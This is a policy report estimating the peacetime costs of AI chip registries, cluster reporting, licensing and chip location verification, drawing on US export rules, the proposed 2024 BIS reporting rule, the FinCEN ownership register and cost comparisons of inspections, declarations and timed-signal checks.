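# The peacetime costs of AI chip registries and cluster licensing

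## What would be registered or licensed, and what counts as a peacetime cost?

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. Companies that train the largest models network many thousands of these chips to work on one task, and the networked group is called a cluster. Some proposals would have governments keep an official record of AI chips, or require official permission for large clusters, before any emergency. The aim is to help a government find and stop the relevant clusters quickly and completely if it orders a halt to AI development. The records and permissions would take time and money from the first day, even if no halt ever came. How much they would take depends heavily on the measure a government picks.

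### Why chips are practical to register

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing capacity easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models: authorities can detect it, sellers can withhold it, and both can measure it. Chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw power, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set without leaving a trace. Price and quantity also make chips easier to govern. An H100 sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so owners already keep track of their stock, and training a leading model takes so many chips that a government could leave small holdings alone.

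Few firms make AI chips. In a 2024 report on a possible American chip registry, the research organisation Convergence Analysis estimated that Nvidia and AMD held more than 95 percent of the market, and that the government could register newly made chips by dealing with two or three companies. That share counts only chips on sale. Most other designers kept their chips in-house and sold cloud access to them, so a register based only on sales records would miss those chips.

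Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend watching both data centres and chips, but expect chips to be the more reliable target. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, while the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

If a government ordered a halt, its inspectors could use a register to find the buildings with enough chips to matter and the people responsible for them. Without one, officials would have to start searching after the order, when anyone who meant to ignore it would have a reason to hide their chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a procedure that starts by counting the chips at one moment and then monitors them, so the first count grows with each year of delay.

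### The ladder of measures

The proposals and rules contain seven measures, listed here from lightest to heaviest. A government need not adopt them in order. The United States, for example, has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022 without keeping a chip registry.

The lightest option is for the chipmaker to record what it sold, to whom, and where the chips were to be delivered, and to give that record to a government. Buyers don't have to do anything. Nvidia has begun to build something similar through private contracts, and its version also tracks location. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" outside the United States (younger cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) to run its free Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, according to TechRadar's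 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A plain sales record is out of date after the first resale, and it helps only a government that has access to it. On 1 December 2026 Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking Washington for the names of Nvidia's customers in Malaysia. He told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

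Cluster reporting requires whoever owns or hosts a cluster above a set size, called the threshold, to tell the government that it exists, but not to get permission for it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for such reports, and in 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls, proposed a rule to make them regular. President Trump revoked the order after fifteen months, and BIS never finished its rule. Ansari reads the order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, which is generous given this history and his own observation that no authority could independently verify the figures companies sent in.

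A chip registry is an official record of who owns which AI chips and where they are. It needs an update whenever an owner sells, moves or scraps a chip, so the duty to report falls on every owner as well as the few makers. Convergence Analysis thought reporting would be cheap for makers but hard to extend to owners. The US government had no precedent for making two foreign companies report a sale between them. It would have to broaden its foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, and allies would probably object.

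Malaysia's planned law falls somewhere between cluster reporting and a registry. Data centres would have to disclose their location, operator, large customers, power consumption and number of imported GPUs (graphics processing units, such as the H100), according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption*. The minister, Johari, has not said whether they would also have to disclose models and serial numbers. Without serial numbers, officials could count chips but not track them between owners. The disclosure requirement also would not apply to GPUs outside US export controls, as he told a newspaper quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

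All of these records depend on what companies declare. Location verification adds a check on where a chip really is, and requires the owner to admit an inspector, sign a declaration or keep the chip able to answer timed signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) finds the same three options in the Chip Security Act, an American bill on exported chips. With timed signals, servers at known locations send the chip a message, and the delay before it replies sets an upper limit on its distance from them. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, which Scher and Thiergart consider the main weakness because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Inspectors need access to the building but no new technology.

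The remaining measures are licences, which require a government's approval before a party can act. For an export licence, the seller or shipper applies to BIS, which decides whether to allow a particular delivery to a particular place. A company that buys and uses chips domestically does not need one.

A licence to operate would bind a cluster's owner even when no chips are moved. The closest existing requirement is in the remote access rule that BIS issued in November 2026. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre that begins to supply more than a set amount of capacity to companies based in China and certain other countries needs American authorisation, even for chips it has already installed. But an operator with no such customers does not need this authorisation, however large its cluster.

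Under the strictest form of licensing, the chip itself checks the licence. The maker builds in circuits that let the chip work only while it holds a valid permission, which the owner must keep renewing through a government or its agent. In one design that Ansari describes, small security blocks hold an allowance that falls with every authorised computation; ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. The government or its agent could then halt the chips by issuing no more renewals, without having to find them. Nobody has a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years before enough chips carry the mechanism, so a programme begun now would mature between about 2032 and the end of 2034.

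### Peacetime cost and its six parts

A peacetime cost is a cost that a registry or licence imposes while no government has ordered a halt. The costs of the halt itself would be of a different order, and would include idle chips, lost revenue, and useful products that arrive late or never. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model by emergency order. If the Secretary used that power, the suspended work would be a cost of the halt, but the hours the developer's staff had spent on a chip register in earlier years would be a peacetime cost, because they would have spent those hours even without an order.

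Convergence Analysis argued that a registry restricts nothing and so would not by itself reduce innovation, though it would make later limits on computing capacity easier to impose. An investor who expects such limits may build in another country today. Although that loss comes from the fear of a halt and is very difficult to measure, it counts as a peacetime cost because it occurs in peacetime and the registry helps to cause it.

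Peacetime cost divides into six parts:

1. Filing is what companies spend on gathering records and submitting them. An applicant for an American export licence, for instance, has to add up the processing capacity of all the chips in each item, under the regulations that CustomsMobile reprints.
2. Public administration is what the government spends on the database, on staff to read the filings and on decisions about applications. Convergence Analysis warned that BIS was badly underfunded and might be unable to enforce a registry unless Congress gave it more money.
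3. Checking includes inspections and location verification. It also includes know-your-customer checks, in which a seller or cloud provider establishes who its customer is and who controls it.
4. Delay is the value lost while chips, buildings or customers wait for an answer.
5. Exposure of secrets is the harm to a company when information from its filings reaches a rival, a thief or a foreign state. Most Malaysian operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, an analyst at MBSB Research pointed out in The Jakarta Post's report, and he wanted a secure reporting channel in place first.
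6. Lost entry or competitiveness is the business that never starts, shrinks or moves abroad because of the rules.

The cost categories partly overlap. If a licence arrives late and the customer leaves, the loss can be counted under delay or under competitiveness, but an estimate that counts it under both is too high.

Some of a company's costs are also costs to society, while others are what economists call transfers. The time an engineer spends on forms is lost to everyone, but a fee paid to the treasury is money that only changes hands. The Malaysian plan has an example of each. Operators would have to spend staff time preparing disclosures. They would also have to pay for all the electricity capacity they reserve, so a site that reserved 100 megawatts and used 50 would pay for the full 100. Most of that payment would be income to the power supplier, and society may even gain if companies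 stop reserving capacity they do not need.

Losing a customer can likewise cost a firm more than it costs society. If a data centre turns a client away and a competitor takes the client on at the same price, the business moves from one firm to the other. Society loses only if the switch leaves chips idle, raises prices or stops work from getting done. The size of the loss also depends on which society is meant, because a client who moves from Malaysia to Indonesia is a loss to Malaysia but close to a transfer for the world. A measure can also have a cost when nobody charges for it. Nvidia charges nothing for Fleet Intelligence, but its engineers maintain the software and its customers' engineers have to install it.

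### Units

Rules express thresholds in several units, so this report compares them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. American export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on.

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. This is consistent with a BIS rule of January 2025 that included a country quota of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that quota with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip. At that value, the 12 million TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule equals 759 chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives about 750, as does the table below.

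Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^20 plain operations per second, for clusters with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. A chip's operations per second equal its TPP divided by the bit length, so an H100 performs about 1,975 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers (15,800 divided by 8) and about 988 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The order didn't specify a bit length, so its threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s or about 100,000.

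| Quantity | TPP | H100-equivalents (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | 15,800 | 1 |
| Threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule | 12 million | 750 |
| Country quota in the January 2025 rule | 790 million | 50,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second, at 8 bits | 800 million | 50,000 |
| 10^20 operations per second, at 16 bits | 1.6 billion | 100,000 |

The 2023 reporting threshold was about 67 to 133 times as high as the 2026 licensing threshold, but they measure different things. The 2023 order counted the capacity of a whole cluster, while the 2026 rule counts only the capacity that a data centre, or a group of linked ones, supplies to the restricted companies. Newer chips do more operations per second, so a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller purchases unless somebody raises it.

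Some bills set their thresholds in megawatts of electricity. Nvidia rates the most powerful version of the H100 at 700 watts, so 50 megawatts could power at most about 71,000 of them. A real site would hold fewer because cooling and other equipment also use power.

### The state of play in December 2026

Governments use only one of the seven measures, the licence to export, at any scale. The United States already required one for AI chips bound for about 40 countries, and its November rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The part of that rule that resembles a licence to operate took effect on 19 November, and data centres that already serve the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain permission. Malaysia has had its own controls on the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips since July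 2025, and its ministers expect to bring a draft disclosure law to parliament in 2027. Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December, but Congress has not yet passed it. The bill now before Congress that comes closest to cluster reporting would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centres above 50 megawatts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The January 2025 rule with the country quotas would have required export licences worldwide, but BIS never enforced it and has rescinded it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). No government is publicly known to keep a full registry of the AI chips inside its borders or to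 require domestic companies to hold a licence to run a cluster, so most evidence on what either would cost has to come from proposed rules, export controls and registers in other industries.

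## How much paperwork does a register of chips and clusters create?

The most detailed official estimate of this paperwork comes from a rule that never took effect. In September 2024 BIS proposed quarterly reports on large clusters and large training runs, and its notice in the Federal Register (2024) forecast the hours that companies would spend on the reports. BIS had some experience to draw on, because it had sent AI developers a compulsory survey on the same subjects in January 2024. But nobody filed a quarterly report under the rule, so the forecast remains untested.

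### What BIS proposed in 2024

A company would have had to report if it had either a training run that used more than 10^26 operations (calculations) in total or a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second. BIS took the cluster's capacity threshold from Executive Order 14110 but raised the network speed threshold from the order's 100 gigabits per second.

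A cluster that just reached 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to complete 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak. Real training runs achieve much less than the peak, and at an assumed 40 percent, the run would take about a month. A developer could also reach 10^26 operations by renting a smaller cluster for longer, so the rule would have applied to some companies that owned no chips.

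Companies over either threshold would have emailed BIS four times a year, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice would have to cover the company's plans for the next six months, so the April notice would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit any answers BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

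The emails would have been short. Most of the work would have been in answering the questions that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) planned to ask about training plans, physical security and cybersecurity, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Few of those answers would help an inspector find a cluster. The BIS paper *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) describes their purpose as assessing capabilities relevant to defence. The executive order had asked cluster owners, as owners, only for the existence, location and total computing power of each cluster. A register meant to support a halt could manage with those facts, a count of chips by type and the name of someone responsible for the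 site. It would probably take each company fewer hours than the BIS questions.

The proposal stalled after President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. In February 2026, an online tracker of federal rules showed no final version of the proposal, formally titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have formally withdrawn it. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president require reports from industry, and the revocation did not repeal that law.

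### Hours, dollars and the number of companies

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all the new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year. If that total is for 15 companies, as it presumably is, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or a little over eight weeks of one person's full-time work.

BIS did not convert the hours into dollars. At an assumed $200 an hour for a mix of lawyers, engineers and security staff, each company would spend about $67,000 a year, and all 15 together would spend $1 million. That is a small expense for the owner of a cluster of 50,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $1.5 billion, and a year's filing would cost about as much as two of them.

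The average depends on the number of companies. If only five had been over the thresholds and the total of 5,000 hours was still right, each would have spent 1,000 hours, or $200,000. BIS did not show how it arrived at the total, so an outsider cannot tell whether it multiplied a figure per company by 15 or started with the total.

BIS also concluded that the rule would not significantly affect small entities. For a computing business, "small" meant at most $47 million in yearly revenue and 1,500 employees, and BIS described every company over the rule's thresholds as a well-resourced technology company. The Commerce Department's chief counsel for regulation certified the conclusion, which excused BIS from analyzing the costs to small firms more fully. The conclusion is easy to believe when the rule counts only clusters that cost more than a billion dollars. It might not hold for a register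 that started at a few hundred chips, because the same fixed hours of paperwork would take a larger share of each owner's budget.

More companies would exceed the same thresholds now. BIS expected the number to rise and expected the Secretary of Commerce to limit the increase by updating the thresholds, but that duty ended when the executive order was revoked. Chips are also faster now. A company needs 50,000 H100s to reach 10^20 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but only 20,000 of a chip that is two and a half times as fast.

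Nobody has published a count for December 2026, but a rough guess is 20 to 50 American companies. About a dozen large technology companies and AI developers probably train models or own clusters at this scale, and perhaps five to fifteen neoclouds do too. The rest of the range allows for firms that own one very large site, often through a joint venture, and their number is the hardest to guess. At 333 hours each, 20 to 50 companies would spend about 6,700 to 16,700 hours a year in total.

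| Number of companies | Hours a year, at 333 each | Cost at $200 an hour | Cost if each company needed ten times the hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (upper end of BIS's 2024 range) | 5,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 20 (low guess for 2026) | 6,700 | $1.3 million | $13 million |
| 50 (high guess for 2026) | 16,700 | $3.3 million | $33 million |
| 1,000 (a much lower threshold) | 333,000 | $67 million | $670 million |

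The bottom row is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many companies a lower threshold would cover. But it shows that the choice of threshold can affect the cost more than errors in the estimated hours. Going from 15 companies to 1,000 multiplies the cost by 67, far more than a tenfold error in the hours would.

### The industry's objection

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include large technology companies, also divided 5,000 hours by 15 companies in its comments on the proposal. It objected that the result, 333 hours per company, "vastly underestimates" the work. It cited industry experience but gave no figure of its own.

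The association is probably right that 333 hours is too low, at least for a company with several models and clusters. Spread over four quarterly filings, it comes to 83 hours each, or about two weeks of one person's time. Those hours would have to cover collecting answers from the company's training, security and testing teams, having lawyers check them, and dealing with any follow-up from BIS on a seven-day or 14-day deadline.

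It is less clear how far off BIS's estimate was. Companies that had already answered the January survey could have reported how long it took them, and CCIA had a reason to publish any large figure it had, because its members would have borne the cost. Even if the true figure were ten times BIS's estimate, each company would spend about $670,000 a year, a real expense but less than 0.05% of what it would have cost to equip a cluster at the threshold. The objection therefore matters much less for the companies BIS had in mind than it would for smaller ones under a lower threshold.

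CCIA also thought quarterly filing was too frequent and asked for reports once or twice a year, with 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. It added that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, because officials would have to review a lot of material quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) likewise saw no adequate justification for quarterly reports and recommended annual ones.

Filing less often would save money, but not in proportion, because some of the work, such as tracking changes, continues however often a company reports. Suppose half of the 333 hours went to that continuing work and half to preparing four filings. Annual filing would then save 125 hours, or $25,000, a year per company.

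With less frequent filing, a government planning for a halt would have older records. If a company bought a cluster unexpectedly just after filing, BIS would hear of it within about three months under its own schedule and could have detailed answers about a month later. With annual filing and 60 days for answers, the same process could take 14 months. Each notice covers plans for only the next six months, so an annual notice would leave out anything a company meant to do in the second half of the year. Filing twice a year would close that gap, and of the schedules CCIA suggested, it would lose the least information. Owners could also send a short notice whenever they acquired or moved a large cluster, which would remove most of the remaining delay.

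CCIA's best suggestion was to let a company confirm that a cluster it had already reported was still in operation, without repeating the details. BIS had not made clear what a company should file in that situation. In its introduction to the proposal, BIS had promised something close to CCIA's suggestion, a "simple notification" for companies with no changes, but the text of the rule allowed a short confirmation only when a company had no reportable activity at all. Making the promise part of the rule would have cost the government nothing and removed a good deal of repetition without making the register any less accurate.

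The association also asked BIS to adopt a standard questionnaire after open consultation, and to give consistent guidance on how to measure computing capacity. Both would lower costs after the first year, because a company could automate answers to questions that stayed the same. A standard way to measure capacity is especially useful for clusters near a threshold. The executive order didn't specify bit length, so the same cluster could count as twice as large under one reading as under another.

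### What an hours estimate leaves out

The BIS figure counts only the time companies spend responding, not the government's own work. Officials would have to read each notice, write questions, check the answers and chase late ones. If they spent one hour for every two that companies spent, 15 companies would take up between one and two full-time officials, and 50 companies would take up about four. That is a small staff, but officials who can judge a security plan for a large cluster are not easy to hire, and BIS was already short of staff and money.

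Companies just below the thresholds file nothing, but they still have to check whether they have crossed one. An operator that is adding chips has to recalculate its capacity regularly, and a developer renting time on someone else's cluster has to add up its computing operations. BIS counted the companies above the thresholds but did not estimate how many others would have to check.

An average for a typical year also doesn't show the cost of starting up. A company that keeps its purchase records in one system and the location of its chips in another has to connect them before the first filing. Large operators probably have a usable inventory already, since they insure the equipment and depreciate it for tax, but they may not record which chips are networked together, which they would need to know to apply a cluster threshold.

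An hourly rate also doesn't account for what else the staff could have been doing. The people best able to describe a cluster's security are usually those responsible for it, so answering questions may delay their other work. The harm from a leak can't be measured in hours either. BIS promised to treat the filings as confidential, but that does not eliminate the risk.

### From clusters to individual chips

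BIS proposed collecting information about clusters and training runs, not individual chips. A chip registry would track each chip, which would change both the number of filers and the kind of work they do.

Convergence Analysis treated the registration of newly made chips and the reporting of later transfers as separate duties, and they require very different amounts of paperwork. Registering production would involve only two or three American vendors, and Nvidia and AMD know what they have made and sold. If three companies each spent the 333 hours that BIS expected of a cluster owner, the total would be about 1,000 hours, or $200,000, a year.

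Whoever holds the chips, anywhere in the world, has to report transfers. American law already requires American organisations to report transfers of some goods, such as defence articles, but reaching foreign owners would require the broader foreign direct product rule that Convergence Analysis described. Owners who refused to report would be excluded from American supply chains, including the supply of future AI chips. That might persuade a large cloud company that expects to buy more chips next year, but a firm selling its old chips as it leaves the business has much less to lose.

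The cost of transfer reports depends on how many owners there are, how many reports each one files and how long each report takes. Nobody has counted the owners, but if there were 10,000 worldwide and each filed four two-hour reports a year, they would spend 80,000 hours a year, worth $16 million at $200 an hour. Each owner would spend only eight hours a year, but the total would be 16 times what BIS expected from its long questionnaire. A government could reduce the total by letting owners report a whole shipment at once and by exempting holdings too small to support a large training run.

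### What happened to a register with millions of filers

The United States recently tried a register of this kind, with a simple form and a very large number of filers. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in 2021, required companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) which individuals ultimately owned or controlled them. Officials wanted the information to trace money launderers and other criminals who hide behind shell companies. Filing began in January 2024.

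Registering under the Corporate Transparency Act would have cost most companies little. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022) estimated that preparing and submitting an initial report would cost them $85.14 each. But the law applied to tens of millions of companies, and the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, gave FinCEN's estimate of the total as $22.8 billion in the first year and $5.6 billion in each later year. With time valued at $200 an hour, BIS expected each of its filers to spend almost 800 times as much as a typical company under the Act, but the company register would have cost over 20,000 times as much in total as the BIS reporting.

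The typical cost was also far below the average. Compliance Week reported a later FinCEN estimate of $21.7 billion for initial reports from more than 32 million companies, or nearly $680 per company. That is about eight times the typical $85.14, so a minority of companies with complicated ownership must account for most of the cost. The same could well be true of chip owners. An owner with one cluster in one building would find the form easy, while a company that leases chips in several countries through subsidiaries would have to work out who should report what.

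FinCEN left several costs out of its total, and two of them match gaps in the BIS estimate. Exempt companies still had to read the rule to learn that they were exempt, and companies that had filed had to keep watching for changes in ownership. FinCEN discussed both costs but quantified neither. It also left out the audits that the law required, because it considered them outside the scope of the rule.

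Commenters gave some figures for the cost to government. One said that FinCEN's existing database for financial reports had cost more than $100 million to build between 2010 and 2014 and about $27 million a year to run, and that the new one would cost at least as much. Another put the cost of notices and enquiries at more than $1.34 million for a single state. These are claims by interested parties, but FinCEN did raise its own estimate for the computer system because it was complex. A register of clusters with 50 filers could run on a spreadsheet with very strong security. A global register of chip transfers would need a database and people to answer questions from owners who had never dealt with an American agency.

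FinCEN expected costs to fall by three-quarters after the first year, since existing companies would have filed their initial reports and would only have to file updates. A chip registry's costs would also peak in the first year, when owners listed everything they held, but they would probably fall less steeply afterward. Large owners buy new chips and replace old ones every year, while many small companies filing with FinCEN have no change of ownership to report in a given year.

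A chip register would have far fewer filers. Even 10,000 chip owners would be a tiny fraction of 32 million companies, and nearly all the owners would be businesses with accountants and equipment records. The $22.8 billion is therefore a poor forecast of what a chip register would cost. A register confined to large clusters would cost far less, even if BIS's estimates of hours were ten times too low.

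The company register also lost most of its filers soon after it opened. Resnikoff, Barganz and colleagues' *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* reports that an interim rule of 26 March 2025 exempted American companies, so only foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still had to file. A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified it as relief for "millions of law-abiding business owners", and FinCEN announced that it would delete what American owners had already filed (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The exemption remains in force, but the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn it and stop the deletion, according to Sidley's *State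 Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*.

Politicians could not win over millions of small businesses by repealing a register of a few dozen large clusters, though the companies that file would have more money and better lobbyists than small businesses do. The register would need to last for years to be of any use in a halt. If a government deleted the records, the companies would already have paid for the filings, and officials looking for clusters after a later halt order would have to start again.

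## What does it cost to check that registered chips are where their owners say?

A chip register kept for years can still be useless in a halt if its entries are false. An unchecked register is cheap because owners only fill in a form and officials only store it. But officials can't tell whether a listed chip is still in the listed building, and inspectors would most need to find the owners with the strongest reason to lie.

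Export controls provide the best evidence of how unreliable unchecked paperwork can be. Exporters already have to tell the US government where restricted chips are going, yet C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China through university purchases and shipments by way of Southeast Asia. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual method in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Smugglers import the chips legally into a third country through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and send them on. The shell company then disappears, which makes any declaration it signed worthless.

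Nobody knows how many chips go missing this way. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips were smuggled to China in 2024, while Nvidia calls the known cases negligible. If those 140,000 chips were about as fast as H100s, they could fill nearly three clusters at the reporting threshold BIS proposed in 2024.

The Chip Security Act would make exporters check on their chips after delivery, through site inspections, signed declarations or timed signals. These methods differ in cost and in how an owner could cheat.

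### Visiting the site

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, says on-site inspections work but take a lot of labour, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. If two inspectors spend a week on each visit, including travel and the report, and each costs the government $240,000 a year, their time costs about $10,000 per visit. Adding $5,000 for travel brings the total to about $15,000. Visiting 1,000 sites once a year would then cost about $15 million and occupy more than 40 inspectors, while quarterly visits would cost about $60 million.

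Inspectors could check a random sample of servers instead of every chip. A cluster of 50,000 H100s, at eight to a server, has 6,250 servers. If the owner had secretly removed 5 percent of them, a random sample of 60 would include at least one missing server about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95^60). To catch an owner who had removed only 1 percent, inspectors would need a sample of about 300. At ten minutes per server, the smaller sample would take 10 hours and the larger one 50. The cost of inspection therefore depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips.

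The sample is useful only if the servers are genuine. US prosecutors allege that one smuggling ring used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). The company at the centre of the case bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and prosecutors say that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in 2025. An inspector who reads serial numbers off labels could miss a replica. Switching the server on and querying its chips for their identities would be more reliable, but it would take longer and interrupt the server's work.

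Inspectors could save on travel by directing a video tour from their office. Avellar warns that an operator could stage the tour or use AI to fake the video. She adds that BIS depends on outdated technology, and that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for BIS's 2027 budget would not fully cover the agency's funding shortfall. Exporters or private auditors could make the visits instead, although BIS has no system for accrediting auditors. That would save public money, but somebody would still have to pay for the inspectors' time.

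### Signing a declaration

A draft of the bill that the House Rules Committee published in July 2025 would accept a periodic certificate that all of a company's chips are accounted for. Only companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries could sign one. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the company kept continuous and secure control of the chips.

Declarations are cheap for owners who already know where their chips are. Two people with knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters in 2025 that the company tracks the chips in its own data centres for security reasons. If checking the inventory and having a lawyer approve the certificate took 20 hours a year at $200 an hour, an owner would spend $4,000 a year.

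That money mainly buys the government a threat of punishment. A large cloud company has assets, a reputation and future chip orders to lose if it signs a false certificate, but a shell company does not, so the draft's limit on who could sign was sensible. But the limit means that declarations cannot replace inspections or timed signals for most foreign owners, who hold the chips that BIS worries about most.

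### Timing a reply

Servers called "landmarks" time how long a chip takes to reply. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the landmark.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a signal. The round trip allows at most 5 milliseconds of travel each way. Light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away and the mainland is farther, so the chip is in neither place. Even a radio link, which carries signals at the full speed of light, would raise the limit only to 1,500 kilometres.

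If the reply took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes parts of southern China. But it could also be close to the server, because network congestion, indirect cable routes and the time the chip needs to sign the message all add to the delay. A slow reply is not evidence of smuggling, but officials would have to try a closer server or send somebody to look.

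Timing a chip's replies is harder to fool than GPS, though much less precise, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, because an owner can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive early. GPS signals also often cannot get through data centre walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out. Anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could still fake its location, so Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their method recognised up to 100 percent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

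CAIS Action Fund expects timed signals to locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A signal in fibre travels that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so the landmark has to be close and the network fast. Export controls require much less precision, because they mostly depend on which country a chip is in. Officials enforcing a halt would need to know the building, and timed signals cannot distinguish between two data centres in the same city. The officials would have to get the address from the register, and the signals would reveal a false address only if it was far from the chip's real location.

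To be checked, a chip also has to be switched on and connected. Avellar notes that timed signals reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Some owners deliberately keep their data centres off the internet, or "air-gapped". Chips also break down. If one chip in 100 failed to respond, a check of 100,000 chips would leave someone to explain why 1,000 didn't respond, and most would have an innocent reason.

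### What timed signals would cost

The think tank IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system, which would need no new hardware on the chips, would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is hard to reconcile with another IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers near major data centres at roughly $25,000 a year each. Those servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

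Transformer gives the lower figure for the software update alone, which may explain some of the difference. Scale may explain more, because IAPS suggested that chip companies start with the chips most at risk of smuggling, and such a trial would need few landmarks. Renting existing servers, as a demonstration on H100s did with Google's cloud, could also be cheaper. The $1 million is best treated as the cost of a modest first programme, and the millions a year as the cost of worldwide coverage. Neither figure seems to include the staff needed to install the software at each data centre or investigate chips that don't respond.

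According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the methods in September 2026 and found that timed signals were the cheapest. Infobae took the finding from MIT Technology Review and gives no dollar figures, so it is unclear how much timed signals save.

The table compares the methods for an imaginary set of 1,000 data centres. The prices for visits and declarations are those assumed above, and the range for timed signals comes from the IAPS server estimate.

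| Method | Rough cost a year |
|---|---|
| One signed declaration per site | $4 million |
| One visit per site | $15 million |
| Four visits per site | $60 million |
| Timed signals, landmark servers only | $2.5 million to $12.5 million |
| Timed signals, plus visits to the 5 percent of sites with suspicious results | $3.3 million to $13.3 million |

On these numbers, timed signals might save little over a single yearly visit. But the servers could check every connected chip daily for almost the same money, whereas monthly visits would cost $180 million. Avellar suggests combining the methods, as in the bottom row, using timed signals to decide where inspectors or a video call are needed. For a register meant to support a halt, officials would probably want some random visits too, because a chip that had moved across town would pass the timed check.

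### What the Congressional Budget Office counted

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates the cost of bills for Congress. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (1 May 2026) forecasts that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each. They would cost $12 million over 2026–2031, if Congress provided the money. They would finish the regulations, process licence applications, identify exporters without licences and write reports for Congress.

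That list does not include visits to data centres. At $15,000 a visit, a year's pay for all ten employees would cover only 160 visits, so the estimate makes sense only if companies do most of the checking themselves.

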